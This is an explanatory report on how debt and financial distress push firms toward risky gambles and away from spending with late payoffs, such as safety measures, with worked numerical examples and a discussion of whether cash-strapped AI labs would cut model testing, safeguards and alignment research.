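# Do Financially Distressed Firms Gamble and Cut Safety, and Would AI Labs?

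## What are risk-shifting, debt overhang and gambling for resurrection?

Risk-shifting, debt overhang and gambling for resurrection are three ways in which debt can lead the people who control a firm to make decisions that reduce the firm's total value. The incentives grow stronger as a firm nears default, when it misses a promised payment. Economists in corporate finance developed these ideas in the 1970s and 1980s, partly to explain why firms borrow less than they could and partly to explain why failing banks lost so much before they closed.

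These ideas matter for safety because a firm can usually save money, or bring in revenue sooner, by doing less to prevent harm. In this report, an AI lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, whether it is independent or part of a larger firm. An AI lab faces that choice whenever it prepares a model for release.

### Who collects first when a firm fails

Firms raise money from lenders and owners. Lenders, also called creditors, are banks, bondholders and others to whom the firm has promised a fixed sum. Owners, or shareholders, receive whatever remains after the firm has paid everyone else.

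Suppose a firm has assets worth $100 million and debts of $80 million. The $20 million difference, called equity or net worth, belongs to the owners. The table shows what the lenders and the owners would each receive if the firm sold all its assets at different prices and repaid as much debt as it could.

| $ million | Assets do well | Assets hold their value | Assets do badly |
|---|---|---|---|
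| Value of the assets | 150 | 100 | 60 |
| Promised to lenders | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Lenders receive | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Owners receive | 70 | 20 | 0 |

Real bankruptcies have more levels of priority. When an American company shuts down for good, a trustee sells its property and pays the claims in a legal order. Lenders with collateral, such as a mortgaged building, are paid first from that collateral. Under the U.S. Code's *Distribution of property of the estate*, the trustee uses the remaining property to pay certain priority claims, ordinary unsecured debts, debts whose holders filed late, fines and punitive damages, and interest that has built up since the bankruptcy began, in that order. Anything left goes to the company, which in practice means its shareholders. FINRA, the U.S. brokerage industry's self-regulator, places holders of preferred stock after all the bondholders and ahead of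 holders of common stock.

When a company that has done harm goes bankrupt, a regulator that fined it collects only after ordinary creditors have been paid in full. Damages that compensate for an actual financial loss rank higher, alongside ordinary unsecured debts, but the injured person shares what is left of the company's assets with bondholders and suppliers.

A company may also try to reorganise and carry on, but that seldom helps the existing owners. *Bankruptcy for a Public Company*, an investor bulletin from the SEC, the US securities regulator, advises that common stock in a bankrupt company is likely to be worthless whichever route the company takes. The reorganisation plan usually cancels the old shares and gives lenders shares in the reorganised business.

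### What limited liability does

In the right-hand column of the table, the lenders are $20 million short. They cannot recover it from the shareholders' houses or savings because the shareholders have limited liability, meaning they can lose only what they invested. This is the default under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies. Shareholders are personally liable for the corporation's debts only if its founding certificate provides for it or their own conduct makes them liable.

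Limited liability moves risk to creditors rather than eliminating it, and creditors can ask for a higher interest rate in return, as the economists Jensen and Meckling (1976) pointed out in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*. They thought this could easily be cheaper than unlimited liability. If liability were unlimited, even small shareholders in a company like General Motors would have reason to track the company's debts and the wealth of the other shareholders, in case they had to help pay those debts.

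The bargain works for a bank, which can read the firm's accounts before it lends and set its interest rate to match the risk. It works much less well for a stranger whom the firm later injures, because that person never negotiated with the firm or was paid to bear the risk.

### Why owners and lenders can want different things

If the assets in the example rise from $100 million to $150 million, the owners take the entire gain, and lenders still receive only their $80 million. If the assets have already fallen to $60 million, a further fall to $30 million costs the owners nothing, since they had nothing left, and the lenders bear the whole loss. So lenders generally want the firm to be steady, while owners whose stake is almost gone have little reason to mind a further loss and a strong reason to want a large gain.

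Jensen and Meckling compared the owner's position to playing poker with money borrowed at a fixed interest rate, with only a very small stake of one's own to lose. They argued that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm in which the entrepreneur had invested $10,000. Such an owner would choose projects with enormous payoffs and tiny chances of success, keep most of the winnings, and leave the creditors with most of the losses.

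How much owners and lenders disagree depends heavily on the size of the owners' cushion. If the firm in the example had borrowed $5 million instead of $80 million, its owners would bear nearly every loss themselves and would agree with its lenders about most decisions.

The theory economists had been using came from Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller, who showed in 1958 that, without taxes or bankruptcy costs, a firm's total value does not depend on how much of its money comes from debt. Their proof assumed that the firm's future earnings are the same however it raises its money. Jensen and Meckling objected that debt changes what the people in charge choose to do, which changes the earnings.

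### The three terms

Risk-shifting, also called asset substitution, means choosing riskier projects because lenders or others bear part of the loss. Such a project can benefit the owners even though it lowers the firm's total value. The standard source is Jensen and Meckling's 1976 article, though they credited Eugene Fama and Merton Miller with a numerical example from 1972.

Debt overhang occurs when a firm's owners refuse to fund a project that would bring in more than it costs, because most of the gain would go to existing lenders, whose loans would become safer. The idea comes from Myers's 1976 working paper, *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, which became a journal article in 1977, though the term "debt overhang" came later. Myers counted maintenance, research and staff training as investments that a firm can choose whether to make, and argued that debt can affect each of these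 choices.

Gambling for resurrection means taking a bet with poor average returns because only a large win would save the firm. The phrase is associated with writing on the US savings banks that failed in the 1980s. Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, described regulators leaving insolvent "zombie" savings banks open. Romer and Weingast (1991), in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, explained why the owners of such a bank would gamble. The government's deposit insurer would have to cover the additional loss if a risky investment failed, but the owners would get the profit if it succeeded, and the bank might become solvent again.

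Gambling for resurrection is best thought of as extreme risk-shifting by a firm whose owners have little or no stake left. Debt overhang makes a firm too reluctant to spend, whereas risk-shifting makes it too willing to take risks, but both can occur in the same firm. Its managers might leave a leaking roof alone because the repair would mainly protect the lenders' collateral, and in the same month put the remaining cash into a long shot. In both decisions, they are considering how much of the payoff would reach the owners.

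This assumes, as Myers did, that managers act in the owners' interests. A manager who cares more about keeping their job, or about the firm's stated mission, may decide differently.

### Unprofitable, short of cash, unable to pay

The theory makes different predictions for a firm that is making losses, a firm that is running out of cash, and a firm that cannot pay its debts. People often say a company is "in trouble" without saying which of these they mean.

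A firm is unprofitable when it spends more than it earns over some period. The loss appears in its income statement, which shows what a company made and spent over time, according to the SEC's guide for investors. Losses are not always a threat, since a young company can lose money for years while its shareholders knowingly pay for its growth.

Being short of cash is a matter of timing. A profitable builder can run out of money if its customers pay six months late, while a loss-making company that has just sold a large block of new shares may have enough cash for years. An analyst can use the cash flow statement, which records money moving in and out, to estimate a firm's runway, meaning how long its cash will last at the current rate of spending. A short runway becomes a problem when the firm faces a financing constraint, meaning it cannot raise money for worthwhile spending on reasonable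 terms. Even a firm with no debt can face this constraint.

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of insolvency, or inability to pay debts. In British law, according to the insolvency publisher Chase Cambria, a company is "cash flow" insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, and "balance sheet" insolvent when its assets are worth less than what it owes. The firm in the right-hand column of the table is balance-sheet insolvent, though it might still have plenty of money in the bank.

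The savings banks show that an insolvent firm can still have enough cash to stay open. They had made long-term home loans at fixed rates and began to lose money on them when interest rates soared. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, reports that 415 of them were insolvent but still open at the end of 1982. Some in government thought at the time that an institution with enough cash to keep operating should not have to close.

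Most of the theory is about financial distress, in which a firm may soon be unable to pay what it owes. Financial distress therefore requires debt. A company with heavy losses, a short runway and no debt has a serious problem, but it has no lenders to whom its owners can shift losses or who would take the gain from a good investment. If such a company cuts its safety budget, the reason may simply be that it has run out of money and is postponing whatever it can. This could look the same from outside as debt overhang, but the remedy would be different. Fresh money from shareholders would relieve a cash shortage, whereas under debt overhang shareholders decline to provide it.

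### What an AI lab spends on safety

Safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power a firm uses, and the delay it accepts, to prevent harm from its products or operations. At an AI lab it takes several forms, which differ in who benefits and how soon.

Testing before release is the most visible kind of safety work. Staff check whether a new model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives users or ignores instructions. Some of this testing benefits the lab quickly, because it also finds faults that would drive customers away. The lab has less incentive to test for a rare catastrophe, since a clean result earns it little and a bad one can delay the launch.

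Safeguards are the filters that block dangerous requests, the monitoring for misuse, and the limits on what a deployed model may do without human approval. They use computing power every day and sometimes obstruct harmless customers. Business clients will pay for a dependable product, so the lab recovers part of the cost. But when a filter stops an attack, most of the benefit goes to the people the attacker would have harmed.

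Alignment research is the search for methods that make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is the clearest case of a late payoff. The work can take years, it may matter most for models that nobody has built yet, and competitors can use whatever the lab publishes. But alignment research can also have commercial value. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers began as alignment work and made chatbots easier to sell.

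Security comes closest to ordinary self-interest, because a lab that guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is protecting its most valuable property. But if thieves took the weights and misused them, the lab would bear only part of the damage.

A lab's accounts don't record delay as a safety cost. Yet a lab that holds back a finished model for another two months of testing loses sales and falls behind rivals, while much of the benefit goes to the public. For a lab that is running out of cash, delay may well be the most expensive safety measure. The lab can also easily shorten or skip it without drawing attention, since outsiders rarely know how long the lab had planned to wait.

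Even a rich firm has reason to spend too little on benefits that go to other people, so a low safety budget at an AI lab is not by itself evidence of financial pressure. The finance theory predicts that as a firm's finances worsen, its owners become more willing to take long shots and less willing to pay for protection whose returns come late or go to others. If this applies to AI labs, a lab whose finances were worsening would release models after less testing and cut alignment research before it cut the features that bring in subscribers.

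The theory was developed for firms with large debts, but an AI lab can be short of cash without owing much to anyone. Whether the theory predicts that a cash-strapped lab will give up safety depends on who would bear the losses if the lab's bets went wrong, and on how much its owners still have to lose.

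## Why would a firm near default take a bad bet?

A small example shows the arithmetic of gambling for resurrection. Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and must soon repay lenders 120. If its managers leave the assets alone, the lenders collect 100 and the owners get nothing. The managers could instead put everything into a gamble with a 30% chance of paying 200 and a 70% chance of paying 20.

On average the gamble is worth 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 20 = 74, so taking it lowers the firm's expected value by 26. But if it succeeds, the owners repay the 120 and keep 80, which gives them 0.3 × 80 = 24 on average. If it fails, they get nothing, which is what they would get without the gamble. The lenders get 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 20 = 50 on average, half of what they could have collected by closing the firm.

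These owners would prefer to gamble even if success were very unlikely. With a 1 in 100 chance of success, the gamble would be worth only 21.8 to the firm as a whole, but the owners' expected payoff would be 0.8, compared with nothing if the firm didn't gamble.

The size of the debt does matter. The table varies only what the firm owes, with assets still at 100 and the gamble unchanged.

| Debt | Owners, no gamble | Owners, gamble | Lenders, no gamble | Lenders, gamble |
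|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 29 |
| 80 | 20 | 36 | 80 | 38 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 100 | 44 |
| 120 | 0 | 24 | 100 | 50 |

The owners refuse the gamble when the firm's debt is 50 and start to prefer it once the debt passes about 57. So the owners of a solvent firm can favour a bad bet, although this particular bet is unusually risky. Their gain from gambling is largest when the debt equals the assets, and it shrinks as the debt rises further. If the firm owed 200 or more, even a win would leave them with nothing, so they would have no reason to gamble.

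A firm with only days left also needs a bet that pays quickly. *Do Nonfinancial Firms Use Financial Assets to Risk-Shift?* (Chen and Duchin, 2019) retells the story of how Fred Smith, the founder of FedEx, gambled the company's last $5,000 in Las Vegas and won enough to keep it running for another week. A new delivery route with better average returns would not have helped, because the money would have arrived too late.

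### The owners' stake as an option

Finance has a formula for the value of this kind of position. A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price on a fixed date. The holder uses the right if the thing turns out to be worth more than the price and otherwise lets it lapse. Jensen and Meckling pointed out that the owners of an indebted firm hold such an option on the firm's assets. When the debt falls due, they can pay it and keep the firm, or walk away and leave the firm to the lenders. If the assets are then worth V and the debt is D, the owners' stake is worth

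max(V − D, 0)

which means V − D or zero, whichever is larger.

Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton worked out in the early 1970s what an option is worth before its date arrives. For a firm with a single debt and no dividends, the Black–Scholes–Merton formula is

E = V × N(d₁) − D × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(V/D) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
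|---|---|---|
| E | What the owners' stake is worth today | The formula gives it |
| V | What the firm's assets are worth today | 100 |
| D | What the firm must repay | 120 |
| T | Years until the debt is due | 1 |
| r | Yearly interest rate on a riskless loan | 0 |
| σ | Volatility: the standard deviation of the assets' yearly return | 20% or 60% |
| N(x) | The probability that a standard normal variable falls below x | Depends on x |
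| e and ln | The constant 2.718… and the natural logarithm | – |

Under the formula's assumptions, N(d₂) is the probability that the firm ends the year worth more than it owes. The second term is therefore the repayment multiplied by the probability that the owners will choose to make it. The first term is today's value of the assets they would keep when they repay.

At 20% volatility, d₁ is −0.81 and d₂ is −1.01, so E = 100 × 0.2085 − 120 × 0.1559, or about 2. At 60% volatility, d₁ is almost zero and d₂ is −0.60, so E = 100 × 0.4985 − 120 × 0.2730, or about 17.

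| Volatility | Owners' stake | Lenders' claim | Chance the firm ends above 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 | 97.9 | 16% |
| 60% | 17.1 | 82.9 | 27% |

The firm is insolvent today, but the owners' stake is worth something even at 20% volatility because the assets have a year to recover. Tripling the volatility leaves the firm's total value at 100 but moves 15 of it from the lenders to the owners.

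The formula also shows how large a loss in asset value the owners would accept. If the riskier plan cut the value of the assets from 100 to 55, the owners' stake would still be worth about 2, the same as under the safe plan. They would prefer any plan with 60% volatility to the safe plan if it left the assets worth more than 55.

These figures are only illustrative, because the formula assumes that the assets' value moves smoothly and that bankruptcy costs nothing. Jensen and Meckling warned that the formula does not strictly hold when the firm's total value depends on how much it has borrowed, which was the situation they wanted to explain. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on the formula, since the 100/120 example shows it with arithmetic alone.

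### Who pays when lenders see it coming

Jensen and Meckling imagined the owner of a debt-free firm choosing between two investments. Both cost the same and have the same average payoff, but the second has a wider spread of outcomes. An owner who invests before borrowing has no reason to prefer either. But if the owner borrows first, promises the lenders the steadier investment, and then switches to the more volatile one, value shifts from the lenders' claim to the owner's stake.

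The switch can pay even when the volatile investment is worse on average. Jensen and Meckling's algebra comes down to one line:

owners' gain = lenders' loss − fall in the firm's total value

In the 100/120 example, the lenders lose 50 and the project wastes 26, so the owners gain the remaining 24. Owners gain from a wasteful project whenever the lenders lose more than the project wastes.

However, experienced lenders who cannot stop the switch assume it will happen and include their expected losses in the price of the loan. Jensen and Meckling concluded that the owner therefore bears the whole cost.

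Berg and Heider (2024) give a worked example in *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*. An owner has 10 and needs to borrow 70 for a project costing 80. The safe project returns 80. The risky one returns 100 or 60 with equal probability, and bankruptcy costs a further 10. If lenders trusted the owner to choose the safe project and asked for only 70 back, the owner would get 10 from the safe project and an average of 15 from the risky one, and would pick the risky one. The lenders expect this and ask for 90, which brings their average repayment back to 70. The owner now expects only 5, which is 5 less than the safe project would have paid with 70 owed, because the expected cost of bankruptcy is 5.

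Once lenders demand 90 to cover the risk of the gamble, the safe project is no longer worth choosing for the owner. It returns only 80, which would all go to the lenders, so the owner can keep something only by taking the gamble.

Later economists disagreed about who bears the cost. *On Defining the Agency Costs of Debt* traces the argument from Jensen and Meckling to Barnea, Haugen and Senbet, who held in 1981 that bondholders bear it, and then to Roberts and Viscione, who held in 1984 that owners and bondholders share it. But even on Jensen and Meckling's account, owners pay only the average cost in advance. Once a firm has borrowed and got into trouble, its interest rate is already fixed, so a new gamble is at the existing lenders' expense.

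Because owners pay in advance, they have a reason to limit what they can do later. Jensen and Meckling's example was the audited annual report. If lenders would otherwise spend money gathering the same information and charge the firm for it, the firm spends less by producing the accounts itself and having an outside auditor check them.

### Loan terms that restrain owners

Lenders also write covenants into their contracts. If the firm breaches one of these conditions, lenders gain rights, often the right to demand early repayment. Common covenants limit dividends or further borrowing, or require the firm to keep a minimum amount of working capital.

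Jensen and Meckling thought that covenants could never entirely remove the incentive to take bad bets. A contract that did so would have to cover most of the firm's operations, including how risky each project could be. Managers make decisions continuously, so the lenders would in effect have to run the company. Strict terms would also block some good projects.

A firm can take risks that its debt covenants don't cover. Chen and Duchin note that covenants typically restrict physical investment and payments to shareholders, but not what a firm buys with its spare cash. A manager who could not get permission to drill a speculative oil well could still buy risky securities, which the balance sheet may show as part of the firm's cash holdings. Covenants written to protect repayment would also do little to prevent a cut in safety testing, unless lenders thought the cut threatened their money.

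Short loans are another restraint, because a lender who decides every year whether to renew can refuse or charge more if the firm has become reckless. But the need to renew can also encourage gambling. Chen and Duchin point out that a firm whose loan is about to expire may take a risk, hoping to show better results by the renewal date, get a better rate and avoid a forced sale of its assets.

### Something worth surviving for

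Owners who expect good profits in later years have more to lose than the balance sheet shows, because failure would end their claim to those profits. This incentive to avoid failure is the survival motive.

In the table, the owners of the firm with assets of 100 and debts of 80 prefer the gamble, because it is worth 36 to them and leaving the assets alone is worth only 20. Suppose they also expect future business worth 30 to them, which they would lose if the firm failed. Leaving the assets alone is then worth 20 + 30 = 50, and the gamble is worth 0.3 × (120 + 30) = 45, so they refuse the gamble.

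Valuable future business makes owners careful while caution can keep the firm alive, but more eager to gamble if the firm will otherwise fail. Suppose the debt is 120 and nobody will advance money against the future business. The owners then keep that business, worth 30, only if the gamble succeeds, which raises the gamble's value to them from 24 to 0.3 × (80 + 30) = 33.

Berg and Heider found a similar divide without assuming any profitable future projects. In their model, the owner chooses between a safe and a risky project twice, borrowing for one period each time. The firm starts with assets of 100 and debts of 70, and the risky project adds or subtracts 20. If the owner plays safe, their stake remains worth 30 and the firm can borrow cheaply again. If the owner takes the risk and wins, the stake is worth 50. If the owner loses, the firm has assets of 80 and debts of 70, lenders expect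 it to gamble next time, and the stake is worth only 5, as in the one-period case. The average of 50 and 5 is 27.5, which is less than 30, so the owner plays safe.

In this model, firms with moderate debt avoid risk to keep their access to cheap loans, and may even pass up a risky project that is better on average. A firm with very high debt has already lost that access, so it gambles, as Jensen and Meckling predicted. The caution also depends on loans being short-term. If a single loan covers both periods, the owner borrows only once, at the start, and has no good terms to protect afterwards.

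### A good name with lenders

A record of repaying loans can also be worth protecting. *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (Diamond, 1989) models a market in which lenders see only whether a borrower has ever defaulted, not what the borrower does with the money. Some borrowers have only safe projects, some have only risky ones, and some can choose. Lenders cannot tell them apart at first, so they charge everyone the same rate.

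That rate is high if the market contains many risky borrowers, and a high rate itself encourages gambling. Suppose a loan of 100 can fund a safe project that returns 160 or a risky one that returns 200 half the time and otherwise nothing. If the borrower must repay 110, the safe project leaves the borrower 50 and the risky one leaves an average of 45. If the borrower must repay 130, the safe project leaves 30 and the risky one an average of 35. The higher rate makes the risky project more profitable for the borrower, who always pays the extra interest on the safe project but pays it only half the time on the risky one.

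Over time, many borrowers with risky projects default and drop out. Lenders charge lower interest rates to those who remain, so a clean record becomes valuable, and a single default would end it. Borrowers who can choose between risky and safe projects may therefore gamble when they are new and, if they survive, switch to the safe ones.

Diamond also found that the effect weakens near the end of the model, when borrowers have few loans left to take out and so little use for a reputation for prudence. A distressed firm may be in a similar position if its owners do not expect to borrow again. Asano (2016), in *Reputation acquisition in imperfect financial markets*, extended the model and showed that the effect also breaks down when interest rates fall over time and borrowers can pledge more of their returns to lenders.

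So reputation does least to restrain firms that have no track record or don't expect to survive. A young company that is running out of money could fit both descriptions.

### How much value does risk-shifting destroy?

The 100/120 gamble destroys about a quarter of the firm's value only because the example is built that way. Hayne Leland's 1998 paper *Agency Costs, Risk Management, and Capital Structure* estimates the loss for a more ordinary company. In his model, a firm chooses how much to borrow and how much risk to take, weighing the tax savings from debt against the costs of default. He compares a firm that can commit in advance to the risk policy that maximises its total value with one that chooses its risk after borrowing, when its owners can profit at the lenders' expense.

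With figures typical of a large American firm in the S&P 500 index, the difference was about 1.37% of the firm's value. This was less than a fifth of the tax benefit of the debt, according to a digest by the CFA Institute (1999), a professional body for investment analysts. Lenders were more sensitive, raising the interest they charged above the riskless rate from 0.69 to 1.08 percentage points.

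Some of the risk-taking near default was not a distortion, because even the firm that could bind itself in advance took more risk when its assets had fallen in value. It still took considerably less risk on average than the firm that could not. An outsider who sees a troubled firm take more risk therefore can't conclude from that alone that its owners are exploiting its lenders.

Leland's number is small partly because it describes a typical large company, which is usually far from default. It is a poor guide to what a firm would do in its last six months. Berg and Heider also criticise Leland for allowing only two levels of risk and assuming that firms with high debt choose the higher one. This meant he could estimate when firms would switch but not test whether they would.

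The estimate also includes only losses to the firm's owners and lenders. If a gamble endangers customers or the public, the harm to them could be much greater than the loss of 1.37% of the firm's value.

### Managers make the decision

In most large companies, hired managers choose the projects, and they usually have more to lose from bankruptcy than a shareholder with stakes in fifty firms. Jensen and Meckling note this in a footnote. If lenders can dismiss managers after a bankruptcy, managers have a reason to avoid bankruptcy even when a gamble would benefit the owners. That reason is stronger for managers who earn more than they could elsewhere or whose skills are useful only to that firm.

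*Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt* (Hirshleifer and Thakor, 1992) theorises that managers favour relatively safe projects because they want the job market to think well of them. This serves lenders' interests, even though shareholders hire and fire the managers. Shareholders can also benefit from a manager who refuses to gamble, because lenders who expect cautious management will lend more.

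Whether the firm gambles then depends largely on how it pays its managers. *Risk Aversion, Managerial Reputation, and Debt–Equity Conflict* (2022) compares firms run by their owners with firms run by hired managers. In the model, managers early in their careers may choose safe projects so that lenders will think them cautious. This can entirely stop new managers from gambling in owner-run firms, but never in firms with hired managers, because shareholders can privately renegotiate a manager's pay after the loan arrives and offer a share of the profits from a gamble. In both kinds of firm, managers in the last period of their careers gamble unless they dislike risk for its own sake.

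A founder who runs the company and holds many of its shares belongs partly to both groups. The shares give the founder an owner's reason to gamble, but wanting to run or finance another company one day is a reason to be careful.

### What people do under threat

Managers may also depart from the finance model because they do not weigh gains and losses the way it assumes. Psychology and organisation research offer two opposing accounts of how managers behave when things go badly.

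Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now or expected to have. They tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to seek it when choosing between losses. In one of their experiments, 92% of participants preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble was worse on average. When the same sums were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000.

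A manager whose firm has fallen short of its target could take a bad bet for the same reason, hoping to get back to the target. But this motive differs from the one in the finance model and does not always lead to the same bets. In the 100/120 example, a manager who felt the firm's whole shortfall as a personal loss would face a certain loss of 20 or a gamble with a 70% chance of losing 100. Tversky and Kahneman later estimated that people value a gain of x at about x^0.88 and a loss of x at about −2.25 × x^0.88. Using those estimates and taking the probabilities at face value, the certain loss scores about −31 and the gamble about −76, so the manager would turn the gamble down. The owners accept it because limited liability means they don't bear the larger loss.

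Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton made the opposite prediction in 1981, which they called threat rigidity. They proposed that organisations under threat take in less information, concentrate authority at the top, cut spending, and fall back on familiar routines. This can work well if the threat is familiar, but it works badly if conditions have changed and the old routines no longer suit them. On this view, a firm near default would be less likely to try a bold new project and more likely to cut its budget and continue its existing work on a smaller scale. Its safety checks might survive because they were part of the routine, or they might be cut to save money.

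The finance model predicts that a firm will become more willing to gamble as more of the loss falls on its lenders, and that collateral and covenants will reduce the temptation. Under prospect theory, a firm gambles because it has missed its targets, so a firm with no debt could gamble, while a heavily indebted firm that was beating its targets would be cautious. The finance model predicts the opposite in both cases. Threat rigidity predicts that a struggling firm will retrench whether or not it has debt.

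## Why would it refuse spending that pays off later?

The firm that preferred a bad gamble, with assets of 100 and debts of 120, may also turn down a good investment. Suppose its assets are certain to keep their value, and its owners can pay 10 for a project that will certainly return 25 before the debt falls due. The firm would then have 125, of which the lenders would take 120 and the owners would get 5. The owners would lose 5 on the project, so they refuse it, even though it returns 15 more than it costs.

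Without the project, the lenders would have collected only 100. They gain 20 from it without contributing anything, which is the 15 that the project creates plus 5 of the owners' own money:

owners' gain = rise in the firm's value − rise in the lenders' claim − what the owners pay

−5 = 25 − 20 − 10

The reason is debt overhang, which Myers described using a firm with no assets and a single opportunity that costs I and would be worth V. If the firm has no debt, its owners invest whenever V is greater than I. If it owes P, due after the decision, they invest only when V is greater than I + P. A project worth more than I but less than I + P therefore goes unfunded, even though it is worth more than it costs.

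In the example where the firm spends 10 to get 25, the existing assets cover 100 of the debt, so the project has to cover the remaining 20 before the owners receive anything. The table varies only the amount of debt.

| Debt | Owners, no project | Owners, project | Owners' gain after paying 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 45 | 15 |
| 110 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| 115 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 120 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
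| 130 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The owners of a slightly insolvent firm still fund the project, but they stop once the firm's debts exceed its assets by more than the 15 the project would add. Debt overhang is therefore more likely to block small improvements than large ones, and a single safety measure is usually small compared with a company's debts.

Myers also noticed that if lenders and owners expect the firm to pass up good projects next year, the firm is worth less today and its debt is riskier, so the owners have less reason to invest today as well. He concluded that a firm whose value lies mostly in investments it has yet to make should borrow less than one whose value lies in assets it already has.

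### Spending the firm's own cash

Companies usually pay for testing and maintenance from cash they already hold, without asking shareholders for more. Myers argued that shareholders have the same reason to refuse this spending if they could otherwise take the cash as a dividend. But if a covenant forbids dividends, refusing a good project no longer gets them the cash.

That helps only partly, because the owners may prefer a riskier use for the same cash. Suppose the firm's 100 includes 10 in cash. If it spends the 10 on the sure project, which returns 25, it ends with 115, all of which goes to the lenders. If it spends the 10 on a long shot with a 10% chance of paying 60, the owners get 3 on average. They therefore prefer the long shot, even though it returns only 6 on average.

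A ban on dividends also doesn't help a firm whose losses have used up its cash. The firm would have to ask its shareholders for the money, and they would make the same calculation as before.

### Prevention suffers most

According to Myers, an investment transfers more value to lenders when it also makes the firm less risky, so owners turn down more of these investments. Much safety spending reduces the firm's risk in this way.

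Suppose a solvent firm has assets of 150, debts of 120, and a 20% chance of an accident that would destroy 100 of its own property. The owners could pay 10 to prevent the accident, which would save 20 on average, or pay 10 for an expansion that adds 20 whether or not the accident happens.

| | Owners' average payoff | Lenders' average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Do neither | 24 | 106 |
| Prevent the accident | 30 | 120 |
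| Expand | 40 | 110 |

Both projects cost 10 and add 20 to the firm's value. The expansion brings the owners 16, so they fund it. Prevention brings them only 6, because most of the value the accident would destroy in effect belongs to the lenders, so the owners leave the risk in place. This can happen even when the firm is solvent and the accident would put nobody outside it at risk.

### When the debt falls due

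Myers suggested short-term loans as a partial remedy. If the debt falls due before the firm has to decide on the project, whoever decides will receive the whole gain. Owners who can repay do so and then invest as if the firm had never borrowed. If they cannot repay, the lenders take over and can fund the project themselves.

The remedy is less reliable when the loan falls due soon after the decision. *A Theory of Debt Maturity* (Diamond and He, 2012 working paper, published in a journal in 2014) gives the example of a firm that needs to borrow 8.25. Its assets will pay 24, 12 or nothing after two periods, with equal probability. After one period, news arrives, and the assets' expected value becomes 16 if the news is good or 8 if it is bad. Lenders who want repayment after one period ask for 8.5, and those who will wait until the end ask for 12.75.

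The firm can then make a small extra investment that adds the same amount to its assets in every outcome. The table shows how much of the gain would go to the lenders.

| When the firm invests | Short-term debt | Long-term debt |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| After good news | None | 1/2 |
| After bad news | All | 5/6 |

Short-term debt interferes less with investment than long-term debt at the start, as Myers's reasoning suggests, but it interferes more after bad news. The firm is then worth 8 and must repay 8.5 almost at once, so any small improvement goes to the lenders. With long-term debt, the assets still have a 1 in 6 chance of reaching 24, in which case the owners keep the gain.

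Even the result for initial investment can reverse. When Diamond and He changed the example so that the assets' value was less uncertain after good news than after bad, short-term lenders still took half of the gain, while long-term lenders took only a quarter. Diamond and He suggest that a mature firm that may need urgent maintenance when its income is low should borrow for longer.

A loan due in a few months can make a healthy firm invest sensibly but stop a failing one from investing at all. An analyst needs to know more than the total debt on a firm's balance sheet to predict which will happen.

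### Striking a deal with the lenders

Refusing the project, which costs 10 and returns 25, leaves both sides worse off than they could be. If the lenders cut their claim from 120 to 110 on condition that the owners fund the project, the lenders collect 110 instead of 100, and the owners get 15 for the 10 they put in. Any new claim between 100 and 115 makes both sides better off. If the only lender is a single bank, it could also lend the extra 10 itself, since it would then collect the whole 125.

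Diamond and He assume that such deals can't happen, an assumption they consider most realistic when many people hold the debt. Suppose twelve bondholders are each owed 10. Each would like to refuse while the other eleven accept less, because the project would then go ahead and the one who refused would still collect 10. If several of them reason this way, the deal fails.

A lone lender faces a different problem because the owners know more about the project than the lender does. Myers pointed out that owners gain by playing down its value. If the project would actually return 35, they would fund it without any concession, since they would get back 15 on the 10 they put in. But if they persuade the lender that it would return only 25, and so get the debt cut to 110, they get back 25. A lender who suspects this must pay to investigate, and mistrust tends to be worst when the firm is in trouble.

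Myers thought that a clause in the original loan requiring the firm to invest would be almost impossible to enforce. Limited liability means that shareholders cannot be made to put in more money, and a court could rarely tell objectively whether a neglected project had been worthwhile. It would be particularly hard for a lender to prove that a borrower had neglected valuable safety research.

Myers saw two other solutions. A buyer can purchase the whole firm, including its debts, and then has no reason to refuse good projects. Or an independent mediator can assess the firm. Bankruptcy courts do this as part of their role, but they often get involved late.

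### A firm that wants to spend but cannot

The owners in Myers's example could find the 10 but choose not to. A firm that is simply short of cash cannot raise the money, and it also chooses differently among the projects it can afford. *Corporate financial and investment policies when future financing is not frictionless* (Almeida, Campello and Weisbach, 2011) models firms that expect trouble raising money later. These firms prefer investments that pay back quickly, carry less risk, and involve assets that a lender would accept as collateral.

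For example, a firm with no debt has 10 to invest today. Next year it will have an opportunity to spend 10 on something that returns 30. The table shows the firm's average final wealth, ignoring interest.

| What it does with the 10 today | If it can borrow next year | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 11 next year for certain | 31 | 31 |
| Gets 24 or nothing next year, at equal odds | 32 | 22 |
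| Gets 20 for certain in two years | 40 | 20 |

A firm that can borrow picks the slow project, which has the highest return. If the firm cannot borrow, it picks the project that is certain to pay 11 quickly, because the slow project would leave it with no cash next year and the third project would do so half the time. It gives up 9 in returns to be sure of having cash when it needs it.

This is nearly the opposite of gambling for resurrection. In the working-paper version of their study, Almeida and colleagues state that firms may even take less risk when their debt rises for reasons outside their control, contrary to Jensen and Meckling. They also expect constrained firms to be especially careful with their most liquid investments, whereas Chen and Duchin worried that a distressed firm would put its spare cash into risky securities.

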